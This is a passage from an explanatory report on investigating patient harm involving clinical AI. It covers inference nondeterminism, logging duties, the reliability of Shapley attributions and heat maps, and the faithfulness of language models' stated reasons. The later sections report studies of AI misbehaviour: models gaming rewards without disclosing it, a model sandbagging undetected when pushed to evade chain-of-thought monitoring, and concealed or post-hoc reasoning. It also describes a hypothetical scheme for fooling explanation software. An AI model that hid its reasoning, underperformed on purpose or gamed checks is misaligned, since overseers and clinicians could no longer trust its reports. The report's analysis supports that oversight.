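The same prompt can produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the top candidate. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model called Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 answers. From the next token, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

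The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. The order varies with the size of the batch, which is the group of users' requests that a server handles together. This shifts the scores very slightly, which can change the top candidate when two are almost tied, and everything the model writes afterwards follows from the new word. Many people attribute the differences to parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that the usual calculations for generating text do not depend on this.

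So even with the full prompt and a temperature of zero, the investigators in the sepsis case could not recreate that evening's conditions without knowing how busy the server was. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slows the model. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two corrected versions. A hospital could reasonably accept that delay for a triage tool, but it would have to arrange the change with the vendor before an incident.

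Bellibatlu and colleagues found that server load had the same effect with clinical prompts. They ran 12 combinations of model, prompt and settings at temperature zero, 20 times each. With one request at a time, every combination produced 20 identical texts. When other requests shared the server, four of the 12 produced more than one text. Investigators who replay a case on a server handling no other requests may therefore get the same text every time, but one that differs from what the nurse received.

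Some products do not allow a temperature of zero. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of language skills, notes that some models that reason before answering can only be run at their default temperature. For these models, the log should record the default, because the provider might later change it.

How much this variation affects clinical decisions depends on the model and the task. In San Diego, Noori and colleagues logged a language model that answered questions about patients' charts for a report on sepsis care. Repeated answers to the same question about the same patient agreed 95.4% of the time on average. Agreement was 98.9% on whether the patient had refused treatment, which is normally written down, but only 88.4% on whether the patient had severe sepsis, which takes interpretation.

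The variation was much larger in the main experiment by Bellibatlu and colleagues. They ran 50 tasks five times each with two models at two temperatures, for 1,000 runs. With the larger model at a temperature of 0.7, 43 tasks led to an order in at least one run, and the set of orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks, the model placed an order in some runs and none in others. In 28, the clinical content changed, such as the dose or the substance to be tested. At a temperature of 0.05, orders still differed in 11 of 21 tasks.

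These were small models, compressed to run on a hospital's own hardware, and Bellibatlu and colleagues accept that a leading commercial model might show none of this. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) also found inconsistent answers mostly in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and much less in three models with 50 to 80 billion. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that short answers vary less than long ones, since each extra token gives the output another chance to diverge. On that evidence, investigators replaying the sepsis case would be more likely to reproduce the words "low priority" than the accompanying rationale.

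Investigators should run the prompt many times and report how often each recommendation appears. If 97 of 100 runs produce a low-priority recommendation, the original recommendation was typical of the model. These runs cannot prove which words were on the nurse's screen, so investigators also need the saved output.

### Ambient scribes

If the doctor used an ambient scribe, investigators need to establish what the patient and doctor said, as well as what the software wrote. The scribe can leave four records: the audio, the transcript, the draft note and the note the doctor signed. Vendors and hospitals often delete the audio early to protect privacy, and some products also delete the transcript.

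Suppose a patient says he told his doctor that he gets breathless on the stairs, but the signed note, which an AI scribe drafted, does not mention it. If the draft included the symptom, the doctor removed it. If the draft left it out, investigators need the transcript to see whether the scribe transcribed the patient's words and then omitted them from its summary. If the words are missing from the transcript too, only the audio can show whether the scribe failed to transcribe them or the patient never said them. Without the audio and the transcript, the draft may be the only evidence of the conversation apart from two people's memories, and it comes from the software under investigation. If the hospital keeps only the signed note, investigators cannot tell whether the doctor removed the symptom or the scribe left it out.

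An AI scribe's input is the audio of the consultation, so replay is little help if the recording has been deleted. The errors that MedStar's tests found in scribes' work strengthen the case for keeping recordings. But a recording of a consultation is about as private as health data can be, and it may include relatives or details unrelated to the illness. One compromise is to keep the audio for a few weeks, or longer if anyone reports a problem. Investigators could then check an error that a patient notices at the pharmacy, but the audio would be gone if a symptom missing from the note became important a year later, when another doctor diagnosed cancer.

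### Duties to log and retain

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and by the organisation using the system (the deployer). Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers such as hospitals, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, sets a different period.

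None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 amendments postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain all three articles, according to *Digital Omnibus AI* by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. The duties will take effect with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 for emergency triage and August 2028 for medical devices. The exemption for older systems also covers these duties, so a triage model already on sale could operate for years without the Act requiring logs.

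Even then, the duties may leave large gaps. For clinical systems, Article 12 states what the logs are for but does not list what they must contain. A vendor could argue that it complies without saving the full prompt or what the screen showed. Six months is also a short time to keep logs for cases of medical harm. In England, a patient normally has three years to bring a claim, counted from the injury or from learning of it. The logs could be gone before the patient finds out that software was involved.

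Rules on medical records set much longer periods. Under the NHS records management code, English hospitals should keep most adult records for eight years after the patient's last contact. German law requires ten years from the end of treatment, and French hospitals generally keep records for 20 years after the last visit. In the United States, Medicare's rules require hospitals to keep records for at least five years, and many states require longer.

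It is often unclear whether an AI log is part of the medical record. A recommendation that a nurse copies into the notes clearly is, but the prompt, the raw output and the viewing times may be on a vendor's server, outside anything the hospital treats as the patient's record. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping the log separate from the legal medical record. This limits how many people can read it, but these retention periods might then not apply to it. A hospital might keep the woman's chart for eight years under the NHS code, but after six months delete the evidence of how the software rated her.

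American device rules require a hospital to keep its file on a reportable event for two years, but the hospital opens that file only if someone connects the harm with a device, and often no one does. Anyone who reasonably expects a lawsuit must also stop deleting relevant evidence, but a hospital that doesn't suspect the software may not realise that the logs are relevant. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), an essay in The Regulatory Review, argues that US policy is moving towards less openness and that federal regulators misunderstand the value of transparency rules.

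Johnston, Adams and Kalra (2026), in *After harm involving AI*, argue that clinical AI may need new obligations on logging, retention and access, but they would not require a record of every internal computation. They point out that investigators have never had full access to a clinician's thoughts and can still reconstruct decisions from the available evidence. The comparison is fair for most of the evidence in the table, but investigators can also interview a nurse about her reasons and check her answers against what colleagues remember. For a retired model they have only what someone saved, so they need more detail in the records of its inputs and outputs than in a nurse's notes.

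### A flight recorder for clinical AI

Airliners carry recorders that store flight data and cockpit sound, so investigators can reconstruct an accident even if the crew die. Noori and colleagues propose a similar system for medicine, called MedLog. Each time a model runs, the software creates a record with nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model version, the user, the patient or other subject, the inputs, internal material such as retrieved documents, the outputs, later outcomes, and feedback from users. The software sends the first message to the log when the model starts, so a record exists even if the model then crashes. Hospitals can add the logging at the point where requests pass to a model, without altering the model.

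Noori and colleagues tried MedLog at four sites, in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States. They found patterns across many patients, such as BEACON's falling scores, but did not reconstruct an individual injury. MedLog's output field stores the output meant for the user, which may differ from what fits on the screen, so an investigator would still want a screenshot or a copy of the display settings.

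One objection to keeping every detailed trace is the cost of storage. The Bern trial generated 223,840 records for 212 admissions in 114 days, an average of more than 1,000 per admission. To save space, Noori and colleagues suggest that hospitals could keep detailed traces only for a random sample or when something signals a risk. This works for monitoring a model's general performance, but much less well for investigating what happened to one patient. A hospital that keeps a random tenth of its traces will lack them for about nine in ten injured patients. Keeping traces only for patients with high risk scores would be worse in the sepsis case, because the system wrongly gave the woman a low score. It would be safer to keep every trace for a few weeks, then preserve those of patients who die, enter intensive care unexpectedly or make a complaint.

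Detailed logs also create a second store of sensitive health data, and attackers could use the logs to copy a model or find out whose data trained it. MedLog can store pointers to the hospital's database instead of the data, as it did in Bern. This protects privacy and saves space, but the database then has to keep its old versions, because if someone later corrects a value, the pointer may lead to the corrected value instead of the original. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* proposes logging patient data as cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the data that change if the data change. A hash can prove that someone altered a pulse reading. It is not meant to reveal the original reading, so the hospital still has to keep the data.

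Staff may object most strongly to the viewing times. A log that shows whether a nurse read a warning can also show how many seconds she spent on every patient, and a manager could use it to discipline her for being slow. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* warns against letting documentation become indiscriminate surveillance of clinicians. Viewing times are also easy to misread. In the Vietnamese trial, doctors ignored more alerts about patients with the most severe tetanus than about milder cases. Alert fatigue may explain this, or the doctors may already have known how ill those patients were.

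The same log can also clear a nurse, for example by showing that the recommendation appeared after she had assigned the priority. Aviation deals with the conflict by restricting the use of cockpit recordings outside accident investigations. Noori and colleagues say that hospitals need rules on who can read the detailed records, but leave each health system to set them. A hospital could open individual viewing times only after a reported incident and bar managers from using them to measure productivity. Staff would still face some risk, because a court could order the hospital to disclose the log in a negligence claim.

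## Whether explanations of risk scores and scan readings can be trusted

With complete logs, the investigators in the sepsis case would know what the triage model received and what score it returned, but not why those inputs produced a low score. Developers often supply an explanation. For a risk score, it is usually a chart with a number beside each input, such as −5 for heart rate and +5 for confusion. For a scan, it is usually a heat map, meant to show which areas influenced the result. Separate software often calculates the chart or map after the model has run, so either can look convincing but misrepresent how the model reached its result.

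### How feature attribution works

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of a model's output. Many methods use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the inputs are the players and the predicted risk is the winnings. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes the calculation as adding the inputs one at a time, measuring how much the output changes at each step, and averaging each input's change over all possible orders.

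Take an invented model that uses only two signs and gives these risks of sepsis:

| | No confusion | Confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Normal heart rate | 5% | 10% |
| Fast heart rate | 15% | 40% |

Consider a patient with both signs, compared with one who has neither. If the software adds the fast heart rate first, the risk rises from 5% to 15%, or 10 points. If it adds the heart rate after the confusion, the risk rises from 10% to 40%, or 30 points. The average is 20 points. The same calculation gives confusion 15 points, and the two add up to the 35 points between 5% and 40%. The general formula for input i is:

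φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of inputs that excludes i. Here n is the total number of inputs, |S| is the number in the group, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, which is one half for each order in the example.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the widely used SHAP method, which is based on this formula. It showed that among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the contributions add up to the output, a missing input contributes zero, and an input's contribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input matters more. The number of groups doubles with every extra input and passes a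 million at 20, so software normally estimates the values from a sample. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) noted that existing methods gave no margin of error for this sampling and showed how to calculate one. Investigators need that margin before concluding that one input contributed more than another.

LIME, an older method, makes many altered copies of the patient's record and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. This sum may describe the model badly where inputs interact. In the table, a fast heart rate alone adds 10 percentage points to the risk and confusion alone adds 5, so adding those two effects would give 20% for a patient with both signs, while the model predicts 40%.

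LIME and the general version of SHAP only need to run the model. The hospital in the sepsis case could therefore use them without knowing the model's design, if the vendor let it submit test patient data.

### Choosing the comparison

The model gives a 10% risk to a patient who, like the woman in the sepsis case, is confused but has a normal heart rate. If she is compared with a patient who has neither confusion nor an abnormal heart rate, her confusion contributes +5 points and her heart rate contributes 0, because both patients have a normal one. If she is compared with a patient who has both signs, her confusion contributes 0 and her heart rate contributes −30 points.

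Both answers are correct. The first explains why her score was higher than a healthy person's, and the second explains why it was lower than that of a patient with obvious sepsis. A vendor could cite the first to argue that heart rate had no effect on her score. But the investigators want to know why the model missed her, and they suspect a beta-blocker hid a fast pulse. The second comparison fits that question better because it changes only the pulse. They should state the comparison and their reason for choosing it before calculating anything. Otherwise, they could pick whichever comparison gives the answer they prefer.

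Merrick and Taly likewise argue that an attribution explains an output only in contrast to chosen reference cases. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites research finding that people explain events in a similar way, by answering the question "Why P rather than Q?", where Q did not happen.

Software often compares the patient with a whole population. Suppose 70% of a hospital's patients have neither sign, 10% have only a fast heart rate, 10% have only confusion and 10% have both. Their average risk is 10%, the same as the woman's. Averaging the comparisons with all of them gives −5 for heart rate and +5 for confusion. For the same woman and the same model, heart rate would contribute −14 and confusion +3.5 in a unit where 40% of patients have neither sign, 40% have both and 10% have each sign alone.

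The software also needs a rule for what to give the model when an input is "missing". Merrick and Taly give the example of a model that recommends people for a job as a furniture mover. It recommends every man and ignores whether the applicant can lift, but in their invented data all the good lifters are men. SHAP as originally defined fills in a missing input from people with the same known inputs, so knowing that someone lifts well makes a recommendation certain. For a man who lifts well, SHAP therefore credits sex and lifting with 0.05 each, although the model never uses lifting. A variant called KernelSHAP fills in the missing input from the whole population, and credits sex with 0.10 and lifting with 0.

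This could mislead the sepsis investigators into concluding that the model had taken a patient's beta-blockers into account. Patients on beta-blockers tend to have slower pulses, so the original method could give the drug part of the credit for the low score even if the model ignored the medication list. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives a similar example, in which an unused input gets as much credit as one the model uses. The original approach, known as conditional Shapley values, is still common, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls it standard. KernelSHAP avoids the error but may run the model on combinations of inputs that no real patient has.

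Merrick and Taly also tried a model that recommends only men who can lift, so sex and lifting ability matter equally. For the same applicant, the values that four Shapley-based methods assigned to sex ranged from 0.028 to 0.375, and only one method assigned the two inputs equal values. Merrick and Taly calculated these values exactly, so the methods disagreed only because they handled missing inputs differently.

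### Why a correct attribution can mislead

A contribution of +10 percentage points for heart rate does not show whether a slightly slower pulse would have lowered the risk score. Suppose two models that use only the pulse both give a risk of 5% at 70 beats a minute and 15% at 110. Compared with someone at 70, a patient at 110 gets a contribution of +10 from either model. In the first model, risk rises steadily with the pulse, so the patient's risk would be lower at 105 beats. In the second, risk peaks at 18% at 100 beats and then falls, so the patient's risk would be higher at 105.

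*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its average output for the comparison cases. It is linear if, whenever a model only adds up separate effects, each input gets the contribution it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which is often used on images.

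Suppose an investigator uses only the attribution to test whether small changes in one input affect a model's output. The test's sensitivity is its worst-case chance of detecting an effect when there is one, and its specificity is its worst-case chance of correctly finding none. Under the theorem, specificity can be at most 1 minus sensitivity, which random guessing also achieves. If the test detects effects at least 90% of the time whatever the model, it will also wrongly report an effect at least 90% of the time for some models that have none.

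This is because the attribution also depends on how the model treats the comparison cases, which may be very different from the patient. A flexible enough model can behave in any given way near the patient and still produce any attribution. The theorem assumes such a model and inputs that can take many values, so it doesn't cover the two-sign table. It also doesn't apply to simple linear models, for which most of these methods give the right answer.

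A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They checked whether attributions could show which way to change an input to raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost all the experiments. LIME and other simpler methods did much better on some of the tables, but not on the images. None of the datasets were hospital records, so the results don't show how often attributions would fail on a sepsis model. But they do mean that a vendor should have to show that its attribution method works on its own model.

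Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the input and rerunning the model many times. In one of their examples, which assumes a known limit on how sharply the output can change, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect with over 90% probability whether small changes to ten inputs moved the output by more than 1%. Many risk models are fast enough to make that many runs practical.

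### Testing heat maps

Heat-map methods measure influence on the score in different ways. Occlusion blurs one small window of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. Grad-CAM produces a coarse map by combining the network's last layers of image features, weighted by their effect on the score. Integrated Gradients adds up each pixel's effect as the image fades in from black. A heat map shows which area influenced the score, but not which feature of that area mattered. A bright patch over a lung could reflect a tumour, a rib crossing the lung or the texture of the tissue.

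In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on the model. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which should completely change any map that reflects what the network learned. Maps from Grad-CAM and plain gradients changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, and Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. Some of the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model.

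These were everyday images, not scans. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also argued that features of the task can distort the test's results. On redesigned tasks, guided and plain backpropagation did equally well. A method that fails the test may therefore still be useful for some tasks, but investigators would need other evidence before relying on it.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays as a reference, and a separate group then marked the same images. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but on average its maps overlapped the reference outlines 26.6% less well than the second group's markings did. Its brightest point also fell inside the outline 29.4% less often. The gap in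 overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, the maps' overlap was 56.1% better than the radiologists'.

Heat maps were sometimes poor even when the network's predictions were accurate. The network scored 0.969 at recognising X-rays that showed support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet the brightest point on the map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. Saporta and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether such misses come from the heat-map method or the network. If the network had learned to recognise these X-rays from something else in the image, a map that missed the device could still correctly show what the network used.

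*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) tested separately whether saliency maps reflect what a classifier used and whether they locate the cancer. It compared three saliency methods on 1,345 mammogram views that contained cancer. In 94% to 99% of views, replacing the pixels a map ranked highest changed the classifier's score more than replacing those it ranked lowest, so the maps did carry some information about what the classifiers used. They were less reliable at locating the cancer. With Grad-CAM, one of the three methods, the map's brightest point fell on the cancer or within 5 mm of it in 58% of views of non-dense breasts and 44% of views of dense ones.

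Dense breasts contained more calcifications, which all the methods located less well than solid lumps. Adjusting for this and other differences between the cases removed about half or more of the gap on Jaheen's main measure. The classifiers also relied less on the cancer itself in dense breasts, so some of the maps that missed it may have correctly shown what the classifiers used. The mammograms were digitised films from a single dataset, so results on modern digital images could differ.

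The result of a faithfulness test also depends on how the test hides parts of the scan, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) found with breast MRI. The researchers hid parts of each scan, starting with those the map ranked highest, and measured how quickly the model's confidence fell. A lower score meant a faster fall and a more faithful map. When they painted the hidden parts black, the best method scored 0.346 and a random ranking scored 0.355. When they removed those parts from the model's calculations instead, the best methods scored 0.336 and the random ranking scored 0.512. The black patches had probably made the scans so unlike normal ones that the model lost confidence whatever they covered. A vendor could therefore pass or fail a faithfulness test because of a technical choice that the hospital never hears about.

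Poolpol and colleagues illustrate one malignant case in which every method designed to explain a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion. Across the test set, though, those methods differed widely in how faithfully they showed what influenced the model's output. A radiologist who checks that the bright area covers the tumour is judging only whether the map is plausible. The model classified 57% of the test scans correctly, so the methods might rank differently on a more accurate model.

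Newer systems that combine images with language appear to do worse. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested whether the maps from medical models of this kind overlapped the finding better than control boxes did, whether they matched radiologists' outlines, and whether hiding the areas they highlighted changed the output. Each of these models failed at least one test, while the conventional chest X-ray classifiers used for comparison passed all three. The newer models can also describe a scan in words, but checking whether the description reflects what drove the answer requires separate tests.

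### Explanations built to deceive

After a patient has been harmed, the developer may have an interest in what the explanation shows. LIME and KernelSHAP run the model on artificial patient records, some with implausible combinations of values. A dishonest developer could add a component that recognises such records and sends them to a harmless second model. Real patients would get scores based on, say, their insurance status, while the explanation software would find that only blood pressure and temperature mattered. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues points to the same weakness, since someone who controls how a model treats unusual cases can change the attribution without changing the patient's score.

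Heat maps are vulnerable too. Poolpol and colleagues cite two studies in which invisible changes to an image altered its heat map. An honest developer can also mislead people by trying several methods and choosing the one whose maps look most sensible to doctors. Adebayo and colleagues observed that visual appeal had often guided the development of these methods.

Investigators can reduce the risk by running their own explanation software on a preserved copy of the model instead of accepting the developer's charts. They can also test the model on real patient records that differ mainly in the suspected input, because real records would not trigger a component that detects artificial patients.

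### Following up a suspicious explanation

An explanation can give investigators a lead even if it proves nothing by itself. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable scanner that stamps a small mark in the corner of each image. A model trained on those images might learn to treat the mark as a sign of serious illness, and then underestimate how ill a patient is if they could still walk to the radiology department. A heat map that highlights the corner would point investigators to this shortcut.

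The investigators could then cover the mark and run the model again, which takes about an hour. They should also cover a patch of the same size elsewhere, in case any alteration changes the score. Jaheen used a similar control when he replaced the cancer in each mammogram with surrounding tissue and compared the effect with that of replacing up to five other regions of the same shape. If the score changes only when the mark is covered, the model is using the mark as a shortcut, even if the heat map that led the investigators to it is generally unreliable.

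If a corner of a scan is dark on a heat map, the model may still have used it. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that an explanation can give an input a contribution of zero even though the input affects the output. Investigators should therefore also ask radiographers and nurses how the images or records of sick patients differ from those of healthy patients, and test whether the model uses those differences, even if they appear in no explanation.

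An attribution also describes the model, not the patient's body. In the sepsis case, a large negative contribution from heart rate would be evidence that the normal pulse lowered the score, but not that the beta-blocker caused the normal pulse. Showing that would take evidence from her medical history and a doctor's opinion.

### Models that can be read directly

Inherently interpretable models need no separate explanation because a person can read how they work. Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Examples include scores that add up points and short lists of rules.

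Suppose the hospital had used a hypothetical score that gives three points for a fast pulse and one for confusion, and triggers a call to a senior doctor at three points. The woman would have scored one. Investigators could see that a fast pulse would have raised her score to four, without estimating the effect or trusting the vendor's software. A doctor reading the score before the hospital bought it might have asked what would happen to patients on beta-blockers.

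A readable formula doesn't show why the training data led to those points, or whether the pulse in the record was right. Long formulas are also hard to follow. Even a simple sum of the almost 600 features in the Bern intensive-care model would take a long time to check.

The main objection is that simpler models may be less accurate, and a missed diagnosis can be fatal. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus. One side argues that doctors already prescribe drugs nobody fully understands because trials show they help. On the other side, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that complex models are necessarily more accurate and argues that many owe their results to fitting the test data too closely. Blackman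 and Veerapen advise against opaque systems that act on their own, but do not think every clinical tool must be explainable.

Recent evidence from chest X-rays suggests the loss of accuracy can be small. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a network that classifies each patch of an image separately and then averages the results, so every patch's contribution is known exactly. It scored 0.907 across ten findings on the scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.908 for a standard network. Over all 14 findings, however, it detected 76.3% of cases, compared with 79.8% for the standard network. Each patch still passes through a neural network, so investigators would know which patch raised the score but not what in it did so.

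The argument from drug trials is sound for deciding whether to use a system, but a trial shows how patients do on average, and an investigator has to explain what happened to one patient. A hospital could reasonably choose an opaque model that saves more lives, but it should first compare the model with a simple points score on its own past patients. If the two perform about equally well, the points score will be much easier to investigate after an injury.

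## Whether a language model's stated reasons can be trusted

Anyone can check a points score by adding up the points. A language model's output comes from calculations with billions of numbers, but the model can also produce a medical argument for it in ordinary sentences. In the sepsis case, the text on the nurse's screen gave a normal heart rate as a reason for low priority. Researchers often treat such text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined a year of papers that used chain of thought, the step-by-step text a language model produces before its answer. Of the 42 papers on medical AI, 16 presented chain of thought as a way to make the model interpretable.

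### Four texts that may contain reasons

A language model generates each token from the text before it, so its stated reasons can influence a recommendation only if they are written first. Reasons written afterwards may still correctly report what influenced it. The table distinguishes the four texts that investigators may receive.

| Text | When it is written | What it could be evidence of | Main weakness |
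|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | Before the answer | Steps on which the answer may have depended | It can omit influences, and often only the developer can see it |
| Summary shown to users | From the chain of thought | Subjects that the chain covered | Another model usually writes it |
| Reasons printed with the answer | In the same output as the answer | What the clinician read | The recommendation may come first |
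| Reply to "Why did you say that?" | When someone asks, perhaps weeks later | Possible causes to test | It comes from a new computation |

Users of leading commercial models generally see only a short summary of the chain of thought, typically written by a cheaper and less capable model, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). Suppose the summary in the sepsis case reads "Reviewed vital signs and triage information". The full chain of thought might contain the sentence "The risk score is low, so she can wait", or it might not mention the score at all. To find out, the investigators would have to ask the developer for the original, which the developer might not have kept.

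Investigators should check the raw output to see whether the language model wrote the reasons printed with its answer before or after the recommendation. If it wrote "low priority" and then "normal heart rate", the words about the heart rate did not produce the recommendation. The heart rate itself may have, since the model had the whole record in its input. The printed text is also the best evidence of what the nurse was told, which matters for deciding whether the software influenced her.

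### Asking the model afterwards

A language model's reply when asked why it gave an answer is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that the model produces this explanation in a separate computation that starts from the answer already given. That computation may not use the information that drove the original decision, and the model may construct a plausible account from the answer alone.

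Investigators' questions can also suggest the answer to the model. If the sepsis investigators paste in a chart that now includes the beta-blocker and the septic shock, the model has information it may not have had that evening. If they ask whether it overlooked the beta-blocker, a fluent admission would be weak evidence that it did.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models' later explanations of answers whose cause the researchers had planted. They asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without intervention, the models included the expected name (here, Einstein) in more than 99% of answers. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the chain of thought, worded as the model's own thinking, that gave a reason to leave Einstein out. With the inserted sentence, the expected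 name appeared in 7% to 44% of answers, depending on the model and which of two types of reason was given.

Next they asked each model why it had not mentioned the name. Some of the planted reasons were mild, for example that propagandists had misused Einstein's name. The three models disclosed these in 14%, 35% and 71% of replies. Other planted reasons expressed hatred of humans, and the models disclosed those in 1%, 5% and 18% of replies. In the remaining replies, the models typically gave a respectable but unrelated reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields.

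The questions were not medical, and a planted thought may affect a model differently from one it generates itself. Hao and colleagues also describe asking the follow-up question after every run with a planted thought, which would include runs where the model still named Einstein. The rates among answers that changed could be higher, especially for the model whose answers changed least often. Even so, the model with the best record disclosed a mild reason in 16% of replies to one question and 99% to another, so an investigator could not rely on its overall average.

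A model's explanation is no more reliable when the model criticises itself. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models judged which text a teenager had written, then explained their mistakes after learning the truth. They blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. One model's explanations referred to stereotyping in 68 of 114 sessions, far more than any other's. Yet the model that described this bias most fluently was also the one whose judgements were most affected by it. A hospital could easily mistake this kind of self-criticism for an established explanation of an error.

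The reasons a model gives after a decision are sometimes informative. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) altered models' internal activity and checked whether their self-reports changed to match. It found a limited form of introspective awareness, strongest in the most capable models tested. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigated whether models can be trained to describe their internal workings faithfully. A developer might one day show that its clinical model explains itself reliably, but without such evidence for the particular model, investigators should treat the reasons it gives as suggestions.

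### From planted hints to newer models

Much of the evidence on chains of thought comes from hint tests. Researchers add something to a question that should not affect the answer, then check whether the answer changes and whether the stated reasons mention the addition. An early example is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by Turpin and colleagues. According to *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar cases that differed in a biasing feature. The feature changed the final answers, but the chains of thought did not mention it.

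Lanham and colleagues (2023) asked instead how much a model's answer depends on its chain of thought. If the model would give the same answer without the chain, the chain had little effect on the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* reports that, in the one family of models Lanham and colleagues studied, dependence was greatest in a model with 13 billion parameters and lower in both smaller and larger ones. The paper then re-examines the measure and questions whether it captures faithfulness or mostly accuracy. A capable model may answer an easy question correctly with or without written steps, and its chain could still accurately describe how it reaches the answer.

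In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that rewarding models for correct results made the chains somewhat more faithful, but the gains soon levelled off. The researchers also trained models in environments where an illegitimate trick earned a high score. The models learned the trick, but in most of these environments they almost never mentioned using it.

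Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), some answers rested on a plainly illogical step that the model presented as sound. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its own answers in a fresh session, it flagged all 13 answers in which people had confirmed such a step, but it also raised 40 false alarms among 69 questions. Investigators could use a second session this way to look for bad logic in a model's stated reasoning, if a clinician checks each result, but it would not show whether that reasoning had produced the recommendation.

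Newer models can be harder to monitor than older ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what its chain of thought contains and less likely to include such information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected.

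OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no evidence of messages hidden inside ordinary text. It also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The tests examined deliberate misbehaviour, so they do not show that Astra gives less faithful reasons for a triage decision. But OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. A hospital cannot assume that upgrading its model will make the stated reasons more reliable.

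The model's design could make the problem worse. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, a design that repeats internal calculations without writing out each step. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about successors that might do all their reasoning where nobody can read it.

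### Wrong hints in medical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a hint test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 questions from MedQA, a public set modelled on the American medical licensing examination. They added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each question and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning with the answer. When the hint was right, the models almost always chose the hinted option. The table gives the results for wrong hints.

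| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Chose the wrong hinted option | Mentioned using the hint |
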